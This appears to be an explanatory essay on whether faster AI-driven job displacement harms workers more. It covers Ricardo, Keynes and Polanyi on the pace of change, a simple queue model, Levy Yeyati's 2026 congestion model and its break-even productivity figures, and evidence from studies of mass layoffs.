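# The speed of AI job displacement and the capacity of labour markets to adjust

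## The claim and the terms it uses

Job displacement is the loss of a job because a machine does its tasks or nobody needs them any longer. Most economic research on automation is about how much work a technology will eventually take over. A smaller body of research is about timing, and its central claim is that the harm to workers depends heavily on how quickly jobs are lost compared with how quickly the labour market can move people into other work. Artificial intelligence (AI) has brought this claim back into discussion. Levy Yeyati (2026) points out in *Too fast to adjust* that workplaces have taken up generative AI, the kind that produces text and code, faster than they took up personal computers.

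### The same tenth of jobs, over two years and over twenty

Suppose two countries each have ten million workers, and firms in both use the same AI systems to automate the same one million jobs. This takes two years in one country and twenty in the other. Displacement therefore averages 500,000 workers a year in the fast country, or 5% of its workforce, and 50,000 a year in the slow one, or 0.5%. After twenty years, AI systems do the same work in both countries.

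In the slow country, about half of the million people in those jobs will retire during the twenty years anyway, if a career lasts forty years and workers' ages are evenly spread. Firms can shrink the occupations considerably by not replacing people who leave. Economists call it attrition when an occupation shrinks through retirement, voluntary departures and reduced hiring, without layoffs. In the fast country, only about 50,000 of the million reach retirement in time, and nearly all the others need new work at once.

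The fast country also has an advantage, because it gets cheaper output years earlier. A fair comparison has to weigh that benefit against the extra harm to workers. The break-even productivity gain is the rise in productivity that a faster transition must bring to offset that harm.

Leaving retirement aside, the arithmetic so far does not show that the fast country loses more in total. If every displaced worker needed six months to find a job, however many others were looking, both countries would lose 500,000 years of work, the fast one over a shorter period. Speed matters in its own right only if workers take longer to find jobs, or end up in worse ones, because many others are looking at the same time. Economists call this delay congestion, and much of the argument depends on how severe it is.

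In an earlier version of his paper, from February 2026, Levy Yeyati, an economist at Universidad Torcuato Di Tella in Buenos Aires, made nearly the same comparison. He imagined two economies that reach the same level of automation at different speeds, and argued that the faster one may be permanently worse off because some workers facing a crowded retraining system give up on work altogether.

### Amount, direction and speed

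Public arguments about AI and jobs often mix up the amount of work machines will do, the direction of technological change, and its speed. Direction means whether new technology mainly replaces workers, makes them more productive or creates new tasks for them. In a call centre, for example, one AI system might answer customers by itself, while another might find the right page for a human agent as she talks. The amount is the share of calls that machines end up handling. Speed is how quickly the firm switches over, whether in one quarter or over ten years.

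Economists often measure adoption speed as the number of years a technology takes to go from 10 to 90 percent of its eventual use. This is separate from the speed of research, since a laboratory can release a stronger model every few months while hospitals and insurers spend years reorganizing their work around an old one. Slowing adoption, for example with a temporary tax on automation, delays the use of AI to replace workers without restricting research. Halting research stops or pauses the development of more capable systems, but firms may continue to install existing ones.

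In practice, the amount, direction and speed affect one another. Technology that creates new tasks also creates destination jobs, which are jobs that displaced workers could move into. A labour market with many destination jobs can adjust to a faster pace.

### What happens to displaced workers

Adjustment is the movement of displaced workers into new work, whether through job search, retraining, relocation or a change of occupation. Most of them are unemployed during this process. Unemployment is a stock that job loss adds to and hiring reduces. It can rise because people lose jobs at a faster rate or because hiring slows, and a fast wave of automation may cause both.

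Statisticians count people as unemployed only if they have no job and are looking for one. Someone who stops looking, and takes early retirement or a disability benefit, has made a labour-force exit and is no longer counted as unemployed, just like someone who finds a job. A country could therefore go through a wave of displacement with an ordinary unemployment rate but several hundred thousand fewer people at work. The loss would show up as a fall in the share of adults who have jobs.

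Social insurance affects both how displaced workers find new jobs and how they leave the labour force. These schemes collect contributions or taxes, largely from people in work, and pay an income to those who lose theirs through unemployment, disability or old age. Unemployment benefits give workers time to search or retrain. Disability benefits and pensions also make it affordable to leave the labour force, and Levy Yeyati treats them as the usual exit routes, with disability insurance for mid-career workers and retirement for older ones. A fast wave of displacement strains the schemes because claims rise while fewer people contribute. In his foreword to the 2001 edition of *The Great Transformation* (Polanyi, 1944), the economist Joseph Stiglitz describes a broader problem, in which rapid change destroys old safety nets before a society has built new ones.

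Adjustment capacity is the largest number of displaced workers that an economy can move into new work in a year, by all routes combined. Capacity may be low because there are too few jobs for these workers to move into, or because there are enough jobs but the workers lack the training or licence to take them or live in the wrong region. A training programme helps workers who lack skills but does little about a shortage of jobs.

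### Ricardo, Keynes and Polanyi on pace

The English economist David Ricardo long believed that labour-saving machinery was good for every class, apart from some inconvenience while capital and workers moved from one trade to another. In 1821 he withdrew that opinion as far as workers were concerned, in "On Machinery", a new chapter in the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. His notice of March that year records the addition.

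Ricardo's example is a capitalist who pays £13,000 a year in wages and whose workers produce food and other necessities worth £15,000, leaving him £2,000 of profit. One year he has half his workers build a machine, and he ends the year with a machine worth £7,500 and only £7,500 of goods. He takes his usual £2,000 from the goods, which leaves £5,500 to pay wages the following year. His profit is unchanged, but he has less than half as much to spend on wages. Ricardo concluded that workers were right to think machinery often harmed them.

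Ricardo then softened his argument. He wrote that he had supposed a sudden discovery only to make the principle clear, but "the truth is, that these discoveries are gradual". On this account, machines mostly absorb new savings and seldom divert existing capital from wages. He offered no evidence that discoveries are gradual, and if a technology did arrive suddenly, his own example would describe the result. His mechanism differs from the modern one, though, because his workers suffer when the fund that pays wages shrinks, not while they wait for retraining. He also did not want the state to hold machinery back. He argued that capital would then go abroad and employ no one at home, while a machine at home employs at least some people.

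By 1930 the complaint had become one of pace. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, written during the slump, Keynes (1930) said that technical efficiency was rising faster than the economy could absorb the labour it released. He called the result technological unemployment, which arises when the discovery of ways to economise on labour is "outrunning the pace at which we can find new uses for labour". The problem here is a shortage of new jobs, so even workers who are willing and able to move may not find work.

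Keynes called technological unemployment "only a temporary phase of maladjustment" and predicted that living standards in progressive countries would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years. His long-run answer was partly that people would need less work, and he suggested three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week to share out what remained. Even so, people often cite his essay as reassurance that new jobs will come. He did not estimate how long the temporary phase would last.

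The closest precedent for this claim is the third chapter of Karl Polanyi's history of the market economy. It concerns the English enclosures, in which landlords fenced off open fields and commons and often turned ploughland into sheep pasture. From the 1490s to the 1640s the Crown fought the depopulation that followed. Later historians called this effort futile because enclosure went ahead anyway, but Polanyi replied that a law that fails to stop a trend may still slow it, and that the rate of change is "often of no less importance than the direction". He wrote that whether people driven off the land found other work depended on "the time-rate of change compared with the time-rate of adjustment".

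Polanyi states his principle more clearly than he proves it. He credits the Crown with slowing enclosure until society could bear it, yet concedes that the laws do not seem to have obstructed it seriously. Landlords packed juries with their own servants, and some escaped a penalty by driving a single furrow across a pasture. He gives no figures for the pace of enclosure with the laws or without them. Sheep farming did create work in the wool trade, but he says such compensation can be taken for granted only in a market economy, which Tudor England did not have. Someone who wanted to leave AI adoption to the market could quote that passage against him.

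Polanyi gives a partial answer in a later chapter, on the market economies of the nineteenth century. He calls it absurd to expect a community to be indifferent to unemployment and forced changes of occupation merely because the economic effects may be negligible in the long run. His objection concerns the harm done during the transition, so it holds even if new jobs do appear. Law & Liberty's *Polanyi Among the Postliberals* also reads him as a critic of change that outpaces social adaptation, not of markets as such. The essay adds that slowing change has economic costs too, which people who invoke Polanyi tend to leave out.

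Writers who thought the pace of change mattered disagreed on how to respond. Ricardo thought the state should not discourage machines, Keynes advised patience, and Polanyi wanted governments to slow change that came too fast.

### The argument in five premises

The current argument adds a preference between policies to the claim about speed. Set out in steps, it has five premises:

1. The same displacement costs more when it is faster.
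2. Displacement by AI is fast, or may become fast.
3. Adjustment capacity is limited, but governments and firms can raise it.
4. Firms that automate do not bear the full cost of speed.
5. Raising adjustment capacity relieves job loss better than halting AI research does.

Premises 1 to 4 are empirical, meaning evidence could count for or against each, although the fourth soon leads to a question of values. Premise 5 is a judgement about policy.

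If retraining and hiring become congested when too many people need them at once, it follows fairly directly that faster displacement costs more. A model cannot establish whether real labour markets become congested in this way, or at what level of displacement.

The speed of AI displacement is the most openly disputed part of the claim. In *The AI Labor Debate*, Teddy Tawil (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace describes an "alarmed" camp that expects AI to substitute for a large portion of white-collar labour within about a decade, a "patient" camp that expects gradual change over several decades, and an "excited" camp that expects AI to create more opportunities for workers than it removes. He attributes the split to disagreements over how quickly AI will improve and spread, and over how strongly and quickly it will create jobs. HR Brew's *Get a move on!* reports that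 more than 200 economists, technologists and AI researchers have signed a statement called "We Must Act Now", which warns of a far shorter timeline than that of earlier industrial shifts. The signatures show that the worry is widespread among people who know the field, but they do not measure displacement. The words "or may become" make the premise easier to defend, because a serious chance of fast displacement is enough reason to prepare for it.

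The evidence is thinnest on capacity. Levy Yeyati says his main empirical limitation is that nobody has measured adjustment capacity, so he works through a range of assumed values. Money alone may not raise it quickly. Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2024), in *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*, argue that labour markets adjust more slowly when a new technology mainly benefits activities whose skills differ strongly from those used elsewhere, because fewer older workers switch and adjustment depends on younger people entering those activities. If AI is such a technology, part of the capacity will grow only as new generations enter the workforce.

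The premise about firms rests on the observation that a company laying off a thousand people compares its savings with its own costs, such as severance pay. The layoffs also lengthen the wait for everybody else who is looking for work or a training place, and the company pays nothing for that. The size of this unpaid cost is an empirical question. Concluding that firms automate too fast also requires weighing the losses of displaced workers against gains to customers and owners, which involves a value judgement. Levy Yeyati gives displaced workers no extra weight in his accounts. Someone who thought that a lost livelihood matters more than an equal sum spread across millions of shoppers would find a higher cost of speed from the same numbers.

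None of this yet shows that raising capacity is preferable to halting research. The February version of Levy Yeyati's model comes closest to supporting that preference. It treats capacity and adoption speed as complements, so the best pace of adoption is faster when the retraining system is better. He recommends investing in retraining and then letting adoption accelerate, and he rejects the idea of a simple speed limit. But in the same model, firms left to themselves adopt faster than is best for society, which is an argument for slowing adoption until the capacity exists. The model also leaves out research. It fixes how much work AI will eventually automate and varies only how fast firms automate it, whereas halting research could also change the amount.

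A person can therefore accept everything the argument claims about labour markets and still reject its policy conclusion, for instance if they expect AI to displace workers in three years and new training capacity to take ten years to build. Someone who rejects those claims may also still accept the conclusion. Tawil recommends that governments pilot applied training and wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job, and he thinks both are worth doing whichever of the three camps is right. The comparison also covers only job loss. Many people who want to halt AI research have reasons unrelated to employment, which better retraining does not address.

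## Why the same job losses cost more when they come faster

Suppose that firms automate ten jobs in a workforce of 100, and that each of the ten workers takes a year on average to find a new job, however many others are looking. Together they spend a combined ten years out of work whether firms cut the jobs over two years or over twenty, but the faster cuts leave more of them out of work at once. If every job seeker has the same steady chance of finding work, the number looking peaks at about 4.3 of the 100 workers when the cuts take two years and 0.5 when they take twenty.

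A high peak in unemployment can itself cause trouble, for instance for a government that has to pay all the benefits at once. But the total cost of the job losses rises with speed only if there is congestion, meaning that conditions for job seekers get worse as their number grows.

### A limit on yearly placements

Faster job losses could do more harm simply by making displaced workers wait longer for new work. Suppose the economy can place at most Z displaced workers a year in new work, by any route, and places them immediately while it has room. If firms displace D workers evenly over T years, D/T workers a year need new work. Nobody waits if D/T is at most Z. Otherwise, a queue grows by D/T − Z people a year and reaches D − ZT people when the layoffs stop. It then shrinks by Z people a year and is empty D/Z years after the first layoff.

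On a graph, the length of this queue over time forms a triangle. The base is D/Z years, the height is D − ZT people, and the area is the total time people spend waiting:

total waiting = ½ × (D/Z) × (D − ZT) = (D/2) × (D/Z − T) worker-years

The formula applies when D/Z exceeds T; otherwise the waiting is zero. The table shows the result for ten displaced workers, each of whom would represent 100,000 people in a workforce of ten million.

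| Placements possible per year (Z) | Layoffs over 2 years | Over 4 years | Over 10 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| 1 | 40 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 15 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose ten workers lose their jobs and one can be placed in a new job each year. If the losses are spread evenly over two years, the workers spend a total of 40 worker-years waiting, an average of four years each. If the losses are spread evenly over ten years, nobody waits, because a placement is available for each worker as they lose their job.

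While there is a queue, spreading the layoffs over one more year saves five worker-years of waiting at any level of capacity. Extra capacity helps most where there is least of it. In the two-year wave, going from 0.5 to 1 placement a year saves 50 worker-years, and going from 1 to 2 saves another 25, which leaves 15. Keeping capacity at 1 and spreading the layoffs over seven years also leaves 15. The choice between building capacity and slowing adoption therefore depends on what each costs and how soon it can happen.

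The timing of each layoff also matters. One extra person displaced on the first day makes the queue one person longer until it clears. If one person is placed each year, that adds about ten worker-years of waiting. If workers are placed in the order they lost their jobs, the extra person hardly waits, and the people behind her do nearly all of the additional waiting.

### Crowding in real labour markets

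No labour market has a fixed ceiling like Z. Mercan, Schoefer and Sedláček (2020), in *A Congestion Theory of Unemployment Fluctuations*, point out that more unemployed people find jobs in recessions. Unemployment still rises because even more people lose their jobs. So placements increase when more people need them, but how much they increase is an open question.

In the textbook model of job search, firms keep opening positions as long as a vacancy is worth more than it costs. More job seekers therefore attract proportionally more vacancies, each person's chances of finding work stay the same, and the speed of job losses affects only peak unemployment. Mercan and his co-authors think firms respond less than this, because each additional new hire is worth less to a firm that is already taking on many. In their 2024 paper, they attribute 30 to 40 percent of the fluctuations in US unemployment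 to this effect.

Measuring congestion directly is hard because layoffs bunch together when business is bad, and people who lose their jobs in a slump might have struggled even if nobody else had been looking. Blank and Maghzian (2024), in *The Labor Market Spillovers of Job Destruction*, get round this problem by looking at large firms that operate in many regions. A national retailer that is cutting jobs across the rest of the country tends to cut them in Boston too, however business is doing there. Using US Census Bureau records from 24 states, they followed workers who had lost their jobs in mass layoffs in local industries with differing exposure to such cuts.

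Where these cuts raised the yearly rate of job destruction by one percentage point, job losers' earnings were lower by a further 1.2 percent of their previous pay, or about $700, in each of the next six years. About half of this loss came from longer spells without work, and the rest from lower pay in the new job. The queue formula includes only the wait for a job, so it may miss a large part of the cost of crowding.

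If the estimated effect grew in proportion to the displacement rate, displacing 5 percent of a local workforce a year instead of 0.5 percent would cost each job loser another 5.4 percent of their former earnings. This is a rough extrapolation far beyond the ordinary fluctuations the estimate comes from, and the true cost per person could rise faster or more slowly.

People who keep their jobs also lose, because they have fewer chances to move to a better one and less bargaining power. SIEPR's *Easing the scarring effects of mass layoffs*, a research summary from a Stanford economics institute, says younger and less skilled workers feel this most because they depend on changing employers to raise their pay. Blank and Maghzian estimate that one additional lost job costs other workers in the same market a combined total of about $17,000 a year. In Blank and Maghzian's preferred calculation,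 employers gain less than half of that amount through cheaper hiring and lower wages.

Evidence from Austria shows the reverse effect, with people finding jobs sooner when fewer others were looking. From 1988 to 1993 the government gave most workers over 50 in certain regions an extra three years of unemployment benefit, and many of them took much longer to return to work. Lalive, Landais and Zweimüller (2015), in *Market Externalities of Large Unemployment Insurance Extension Programs*, found that people aged 50 to 54 in the same regions who did not qualify, but competed for similar vacancies, had unemployment spells six to eight weeks shorter than similar people elsewhere. This advantage disappeared as the programme wound down.

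*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) reports on a French trial that randomly varied the share of eligible young job seekers who received help with their search. Those who got help were more likely to have a stable job after eight months, but the gains faded and had come partly at the expense of people who got none, especially in weak labour markets. Where jobs are scarce, a programme can change who gets them without making the queue much shorter. These findings concern competition for jobs, and a shortage of training places would create a different sort of queue.

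Labour markets also recover slowly for reasons other than congestion. Hall and Kudlyak, in *Why Has the US Economy Recovered So Consistently from Every Recession*, note that overall unemployment falls much more slowly than individual unemployed people find jobs. One reason they give is that people who lose a job often pass through several brief jobs before finding a stable one, which could happen at any pace of displacement. But they also find that during recoveries unemployment stays unusually high among people who did not lose a job in the recession, which suggests that one group's job losses affect others.

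### Levy Yeyati's model of a crowded transition

The November 2026 version of *Too fast to adjust* is the most detailed attempt to estimate how the speed of AI job displacement affects its economic cost. Like the February version, it holds the eventual amount of automation fixed. Levy Yeyati sets that amount at 35 percent of work and assumes that firms have already completed a tenth of the change, so 31.5 percent of the workforce is still to be displaced at any speed.

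Adoption follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, fastest at the halfway point and slow again at the end. If a is the share of the eventual change that firms have completed, it grows each year by

κ × a × (1 − a)

where κ (kappa) sets the speed. With κ = 0.30, adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 percent. With κ = 1 it takes 4.4 years, which is 70 percent shorter. Displacement peaks when a reaches one half. On the slower path that happens after about seven years, with 2.6 percent of the workforce losing their jobs in a year. On the faster path it happens after about two, at a rate of 8.75 percent. In a workforce of ten million, those peaks are 262,500 and 875,000 workers a year.

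Displaced workers join a pool of people retraining or looking for work. In place of a hard ceiling on placements, Levy Yeyati uses a curve:

M = Z × (1 − e^(−ρU/Z))

Here M is the number of people who move into new work in a year, U is the number in the pool, Z is adjustment capacity and ρ (rho) is the rate at which people would move into new work without crowding. When the pool is small, there is little crowding and M is close to ρU. As the pool grows, M levels off towards Z.

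In a workforce of 100, with Z at his central value of 2.625 placements a year and ρ at 1.26, the curve gives one person alone in the pool a placement rate of about 1.0 a year, so she can expect to wait a year. With ten people in the pool, each person's rate drops to 0.26 and the expected wait rises to nearly four years. An eleventh person would have almost the same chance as the other ten but would add only about 0.01 placements a year to the total, so nearly all of her chance comes from lowering theirs. This effect would disappear if placements rose in proportion to the pool.

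In the model, wages also fall in the parts of the economy that absorb retrained workers, because those workers compete for jobs there. With the model's central values, these wages end up about 22 percent below their starting point on the slower path and about 18 percent below on the faster one. The drop is smaller on the faster path only because fewer people ever move into those jobs.

A displaced worker has an opportunity to leave the labour force for good about once every three and a half years on average, for example on a disability benefit or a pension. She takes it if it is worth more to her than staying. Staying is less attractive when the queue is long, because she can expect to wait longer for a job, and when wages are falling, because that job would pay less.

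### Where the numbers come from

Levy Yeyati uses records of publicly funded training in the United States to set the uncrowded rate ρ, which corresponds to an average of about nine and a half months. Pay after displacement and the share of workers who leave the labour force come from the January 2024 Displaced Worker Supplement, a survey of Americans who have lost jobs. Among its 1,425 displaced workers aged 20 to 67, about 4 percent of those under 35, 6 percent of those aged 35 to 54 and 18 percent of older workers had left the labour force. The age-weighted average is 8.0 percent.

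He adjusts the model so that 8.0 percent of displaced workers also leave the labour force on the slower path when capacity equals that path's peak displacement. The 8.0 percent is therefore an input, and the model predicts only the exit share at other speeds and capacities. The input is also rough because the survey is a snapshot, which can include people who found work, left it and then stopped looking. The survey also does not record how crowded the labour market was when they stopped.

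Levy Yeyati takes the sensitivity of the decision to leave the labour force from Robert Valletta's research on American benefit extensions. Among people unemployed for at least six months, ten more weeks of potential benefit cut the monthly chance of leaving by about half a percentage point, from 9.3 percent. Levy Yeyati assumes that a quarter of that change is lasting. To value the time of people who have left, he uses a field experiment by Mas and Pallais that offered job applicants different combinations of hours and pay. It implies that an hour outside work is worth 58 percent of what the person would have earned.

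### What the faster path costs

At the central level of capacity, shortening the transition from 14.6 to 4.4 years raises the share of displaced workers who leave the labour force from 8.0 to 26.0 percent. In a workforce of ten million, the number who leave rises from about 250,000 to about 820,000.

The faster path also brings the productivity gain sooner, which is worth about six extra years of the full gain before discounting. For the faster path to break even in terms of market output, full adoption would have to raise labour productivity 12.0 percent above its starting level. The benefit of arriving early lasts only until the slower economy catches up, while someone who leaves the labour force at 50 loses every remaining year of work.

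Of the 12.0 points, 8.1 come from additional exits and 3.8 from additional time spent waiting and retraining. His welfare measure counts the value of free time to people who have left, which reduces the contribution from exits to 3.4 points and the break-even gain to 7.2 percent. He assigns no such value to time in the pool because, he argues, people there are busy searching and training. If they do get some value from that time, 7.2 percent is too high.

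Speeding up again, from 4.4 years to about 2.2, requires a gain of 11.0 percent on the welfare measure and 17.5 percent in output. The next table compares the 14.6-year and 4.4-year paths at different levels of capacity.

| Capacity (percent of workforce per year) | Break-even gain, welfare (percent) | Break-even gain, market output (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 5.25 | 3.4 | 5.5 |
| 2.63 | 7.2 | 12.0 |
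| 1.31 | 9.0 | 15.5 |
| 0.66 | 8.1 | 14.5 |
| 0.44 | 7.6 | 13.6 |

As capacity shrinks, the break-even gain rises and then falls. It falls because, when there are very few places, many workers give up even on the slower path, so the faster path causes less additional loss. At half the central capacity, 24.4 percent leave on the slower path and 45.3 percent on the faster one. The simple queue formula produces no such decline because workers in it wait as long as they have to.

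The table measures only the additional cost of automating faster. That cost is small in the last row because a country with very poor capacity to adjust would have a bad transition at either speed, so the row is not evidence that such a country can automate quickly without harm.

In the model, displacing one worker also harms others. A worker displaced at the peak of the slower path causes a total loss of 2.51 years of average earnings, of which she bears 1.22 and other people in the pool bear 1.29. If she loses her job five years later, the loss to others is 0.46 years. Discounting alone would have reduced it only to about 1.06, so most of the improvement comes from a shorter queue. Doubling capacity cuts the loss to others at the peak to 0.31 years, and halving capacity raises it to 1.85.

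Levy Yeyati keeps wages fixed in this calculation, so it covers only the effect of the shared queue. It also allows for workers who give up and make room for the rest, as the older Austrians did. Because this reduces the loss to others, he cannot prove that the loss is always positive, but it is in every case he computes.

A rough comparison with the American estimates suggests that 1.29 is on the high side. About a third of Blank and Maghzian's $17,000 a year falls on the unemployed and people who have recently lost jobs, the closest equivalent to the pool. If that lasted for the six years they track earnings, it would total $34,000 in 2015 prices, or roughly 0.6 years of earnings on Levy Yeyati's scale. That is between his figures for the central capacity and for twice that capacity. But Blank and Maghzian's data come from a labour market absorbing ordinary layoffs, and a wave that displaced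 nearly a third of the workforce might crowd it far more.

### How far to trust the break-even figures

These results depend on Z, which is an assumption. Levy Yeyati sets its central value equal to the peak displacement on the slower path. That is a convenient reference point, but it isn't an estimate of how many people the United States or any other country can place. He also assumes the shape of the placement curve. A different curve with the same general behaviour gives a break-even welfare gain of 7.4 percent instead of 7.2, so the exact shape seems to matter little at the central capacity. Letting capacity grow by 5 percent a year lowers the figure only to 6.5 percent.

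The model also does not predict how large the productivity gain will be. It calculates the gain that would justify the faster path, and Levy Yeyati compares these thresholds with three outside figures. One, based on the working hours people report, is 1.4 percent, too small to justify the faster path at any capacity in the table. The other two come from low and high scenarios published in 2024 by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and compound to about 4.1 and 9.4 percent over ten years.

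On the welfare measure, the gain in the high OECD scenario justifies the faster path at every capacity shown, since the largest break-even gain is 9.0 percent. The gain in the low scenario justifies it only at the highest capacity. On market output, the high scenario's gain is too small to justify the faster path at the central capacity or any lower one. Someone who expects AI to raise productivity by 15 percent could accept all of Levy Yeyati's account of congestion and still prefer the 4.4-year transition.

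The conclusion is sensitive to the value of time outside work. If an hour away from work is worth 30 percent of earnings instead of 58, the break-even welfare gain at central capacity rises to 9.5 percent, just above the gain in the high scenario. The lower value is plausible because the 58 percent comes from an experiment with unemployed job applicants, not people whom automation had permanently displaced.

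The amount of automation matters at least as much. If machines eventually take over 25 percent of work instead of 35 and capacity stays the same, the threshold drops to 3.8 percent. At 45 percent, it is 9.9 percent. More automation should also bring a larger productivity gain, so these figures alone do not show whether speed becomes harder to justify.

Two simplifications concerning age bias the model's estimates in opposite directions. Levy Yeyati values each exit over the same standard remaining career, however long the worker has waited, which can overstate what she loses after a long wait. The model also assumes that every automated job displaces a worker, however slowly firms automate. It therefore leaves out attrition, probably the most obvious advantage of going slowly, and so may understate the cost of speed.

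It also leaves out debt and savings. Levy Yeyati cites Beraja and Zorzi, who find in a model that automation can be too fast when displaced workers move slowly and cannot borrow. Levy Yeyati also cites Lehr and Restrepo, who find gains from making such changes gradually.

### What changed after February

The February 2026 version made a stronger claim. In it, Levy Yeyati calculated a single best speed for society, κ = 0.36, which means a transition of about 12 years. The market speed was 0.90, or about 5 years. The version that the Inter-American Development Bank published in April still placed the best speed below the market's. *Too Old to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026), a companion paper, separates older from younger workers and finds that the best speed depends on age. The best transition takes about 13 years if three quarters of displaced workers are young and about 18 years if only 35 percent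 are.

Neither number in the February comparison is an estimate. Levy Yeyati labels the market speed "illustrative", and the best speed depends heavily on how much harm he assigns to leaving the labour force. He treats each year someone spends outside it as five times as harmful as a year of unemployment. According to his list of calibration targets, he sets the harm of leaving to match the gap between the two speeds, though the model is supposed to show how large that gap is.

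He compared transitions of about 29 and 4.4 years. His case against the faster one rested on the people who left work for good, about 15 percent of the working-age population against 7 percent on the slower path, and on the weight he gave them. Income alone would not have produced the result, because workers' total earnings were higher on the faster path until about year 76 and less than 1 percent lower at the end.

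Crowding also worked differently in the February version. Workers retrained successfully at a constant rate of 0.20 a year, or after five years on average, however many were in the queue. A rush of new arrivals made waiting more unpleasant, and some workers gave up, but it didn't slow down those who stayed. Crowding was defined as new arrivals relative to the number already waiting, so a long queue could count as uncrowded once layoffs had slowed. In the November version, people wait longer when the queue is long relative to capacity, which is much closer to the ordinary meaning of congestion.

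With that change, Levy Yeyati dropped the claim about a best speed. The later version compares particular pairs of speeds and "makes no claim about a global optimal diffusion path". An appendix does show, though, that for some sizes of productivity gain a best speed must exist between never adopting and adopting overnight. He declines to draw policy conclusions from this because capacity itself would change over such long periods. He also dropped the sentence saying that adoption speed alone determines how well people fare in the transition. The new results depend strongly on capacity, the size of the productivity gain and the amount of automation.

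The November paper also drops the claim that better retraining always strengthens the case for a faster transition. February's advice to invest in capacity and then let adoption accelerate relied on it. In November's table, the claim holds once retraining capacity is above about 1.3 percent of the workforce a year. Below that level, adding capacity at first makes the faster path harder to justify, because it keeps workers in the workforce on the slower path who would still be driven out on the faster one.

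## Sudden layoffs and gradual decline in past cases

Levy Yeyati can change the speed of automation in his model and keep everything else the same, but economists who study real job losses have to compare cases that differ in several ways at once. Some have followed people who lost their jobs in mass layoffs, in good years and in recessions, and others have followed people whose occupations shrank over decades. If faster displacement harms workers more, they should lose most when many others lose their jobs at the same time, and least when their occupation shrinks slowly.

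### What a mass layoff costs

Much of this research builds on *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1992; published in the *American Economic Review* in 1993). Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan matched the quarterly pay of a 5 percent sample of Pennsylvania workers from 1974 to 1986 to records of their employers. They selected people born between 1930 and 1959 who had worked for one firm since at least 1974. Of these, 9,568 left their firm between 1980 and 1986 and 14,028 stayed.

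The records do not include workers' reasons for leaving, so the three economists looked separately at people who left firms that had shrunk by more than 30 percent since the late 1970s, assuming that most of them had been laid off. They compared each person's later pay with an estimate of what that person would have earned by staying. Six years after leaving, these workers earned about $1,500 a quarter less than expected, a loss equal to 25 percent of their former pay. Their pay had started to fall three years before they left, and it hardly recovered after the third year after they left. People who left healthier firms caught up within three to five years.

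Workers lost more if they had to change sector. Six years after being laid off, manufacturing workers who found another manufacturing job earned 18 to 20 percent less than expected, and those who left manufacturing earned 38 percent less. This matters for automation because a machine that takes over an occupation also removes the similar jobs that laid-off workers would otherwise look for first.

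The 25 percent figure covers only people who went on working, because Jacobson and colleagues included only workers with some pay in every calendar year. About a fifth of the long-serving workers who left their firms never earned a wage in Pennsylvania again. Some had retired, moved to another state or started a business, and others had found no work. The study therefore provides little evidence on labour-force exit, which accounts for most of the cost of speed in Levy Yeyati's model.

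Pennsylvania also offered a rough test of whether displaced workers lose more when many other people are looking for work. In 1982 and 1983 unemployment averaged 13.5 percent in Pittsburgh and 8.5 percent in Philadelphia. Among workers from the same industries, those who lost jobs around Pittsburgh had long-term earnings losses about $700 a quarter larger than those around Philadelphia. But Jacobson and his co-authors estimated that if the whole state had been as strong as Philadelphia, the average long-term loss would have been only 30 percent smaller. Most of the loss came from losing a long-held job, rather than from the weak local economy. However, unemployment was also high in Philadelphia, so a comparison with a tight labour market might have shown a bigger difference.

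### Losses in good years and bad years

Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, made that comparison for the whole United States, using Social Security earnings records from 1974 to 2008 for a 1 percent sample of men. They counted a man as displaced if he was 50 or younger, had at least three years with an employer of 50 or more people, and left while that employer was shrinking by at least 30 percent. They compared these men with similar men who kept their jobs in that year and the next two. They then added up the lost earnings over twenty years, discounting them by 5 percent a year so that early losses count for more.

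Among men laid off from 1980 to 2005, those who lost their jobs when national unemployment was below 6 percent lost an average of 1.4 years of their former earnings. Those laid off when it was above 8 percent lost an average of 2.8 years.

| Unemployment rate in the year of the layoff | Loss in years of former earnings | Loss as a share of expected earnings over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5 percent | 1.06 | 9.9 percent |
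| 5.0 to 5.9 percent | 1.56 | 10.9 percent |
| 6.0 to 6.9 percent | 1.58 | 10.7 percent |
| 7.0 to 7.9 percent | 2.07 | 14.4 percent |
| 8 percent or more | 2.82 | 19.8 percent |

The loss barely changes between 5 and 7 percent unemployment, then rises at higher rates. The bottom row is also the least certain, since it covers only about 24 months, all from the recession of the early 1980s and its aftermath. Over the whole period, the unemployment rate accounts for only about a quarter of the year-to-year variation in losses.

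Job loss reduced men's earnings more in recessions than in expansions, and the difference lasted. Men who lost their jobs in recessions earned 39 percent less in the first year and still earned 15 to 20 percent less ten to twenty years later. For men who lost their jobs in expansions, the losses were 25 percent and about 10 percent. Timing mattered most for men in their twenties, whose total losses equalled 1.7 years of their former earnings in an expansion and 4.0 years in a recession. Men in their fifties, who were followed for only ten years, lost 1.7 and 2.1 years.

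These findings are hard to reconcile with the textbook model of job search, in which job seekers are not hurt when many others are also looking for work. Davis and von Wachter ran a version of that model in which workers can also look for a better job while employed. It predicted earnings losses less than a quarter as large as the actual ones, and the predicted losses hardly varied with the state of the economy.

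Severe losses fall on workers who had held a stable job at a larger employer for years. American employers laid off about nine million people a quarter in 2011, and Davis and von Wachter think many of these layoffs, perhaps most, caused little hardship. A wave of automation that mainly hit short-term staff would probably cause smaller losses per person.

Germany has stronger employment protection and more generous benefits, but the pattern there is much the same. In *The Costs of Job Displacement over the Business Cycle and Its Sources*, Schmieder, von Wachter and Heining (2022) used social security records from 1975 to 2009 for a quarter of all German workers. They matched each man who lost a long-held job in a mass layoff with one who had not, but who was of similar age, education, pay and length of service and worked for a similar employer. Ten years later, the displaced men's earnings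 had fallen by about 15 percent relative to those of their counterparts, and a substantial loss remained after fifteen years. The short-term loss was 13 percent for men laid off at the peak of the business cycle and 25 percent for those laid off at the bottom. Differences among the workers and the firms that laid them off explained little of this gap.

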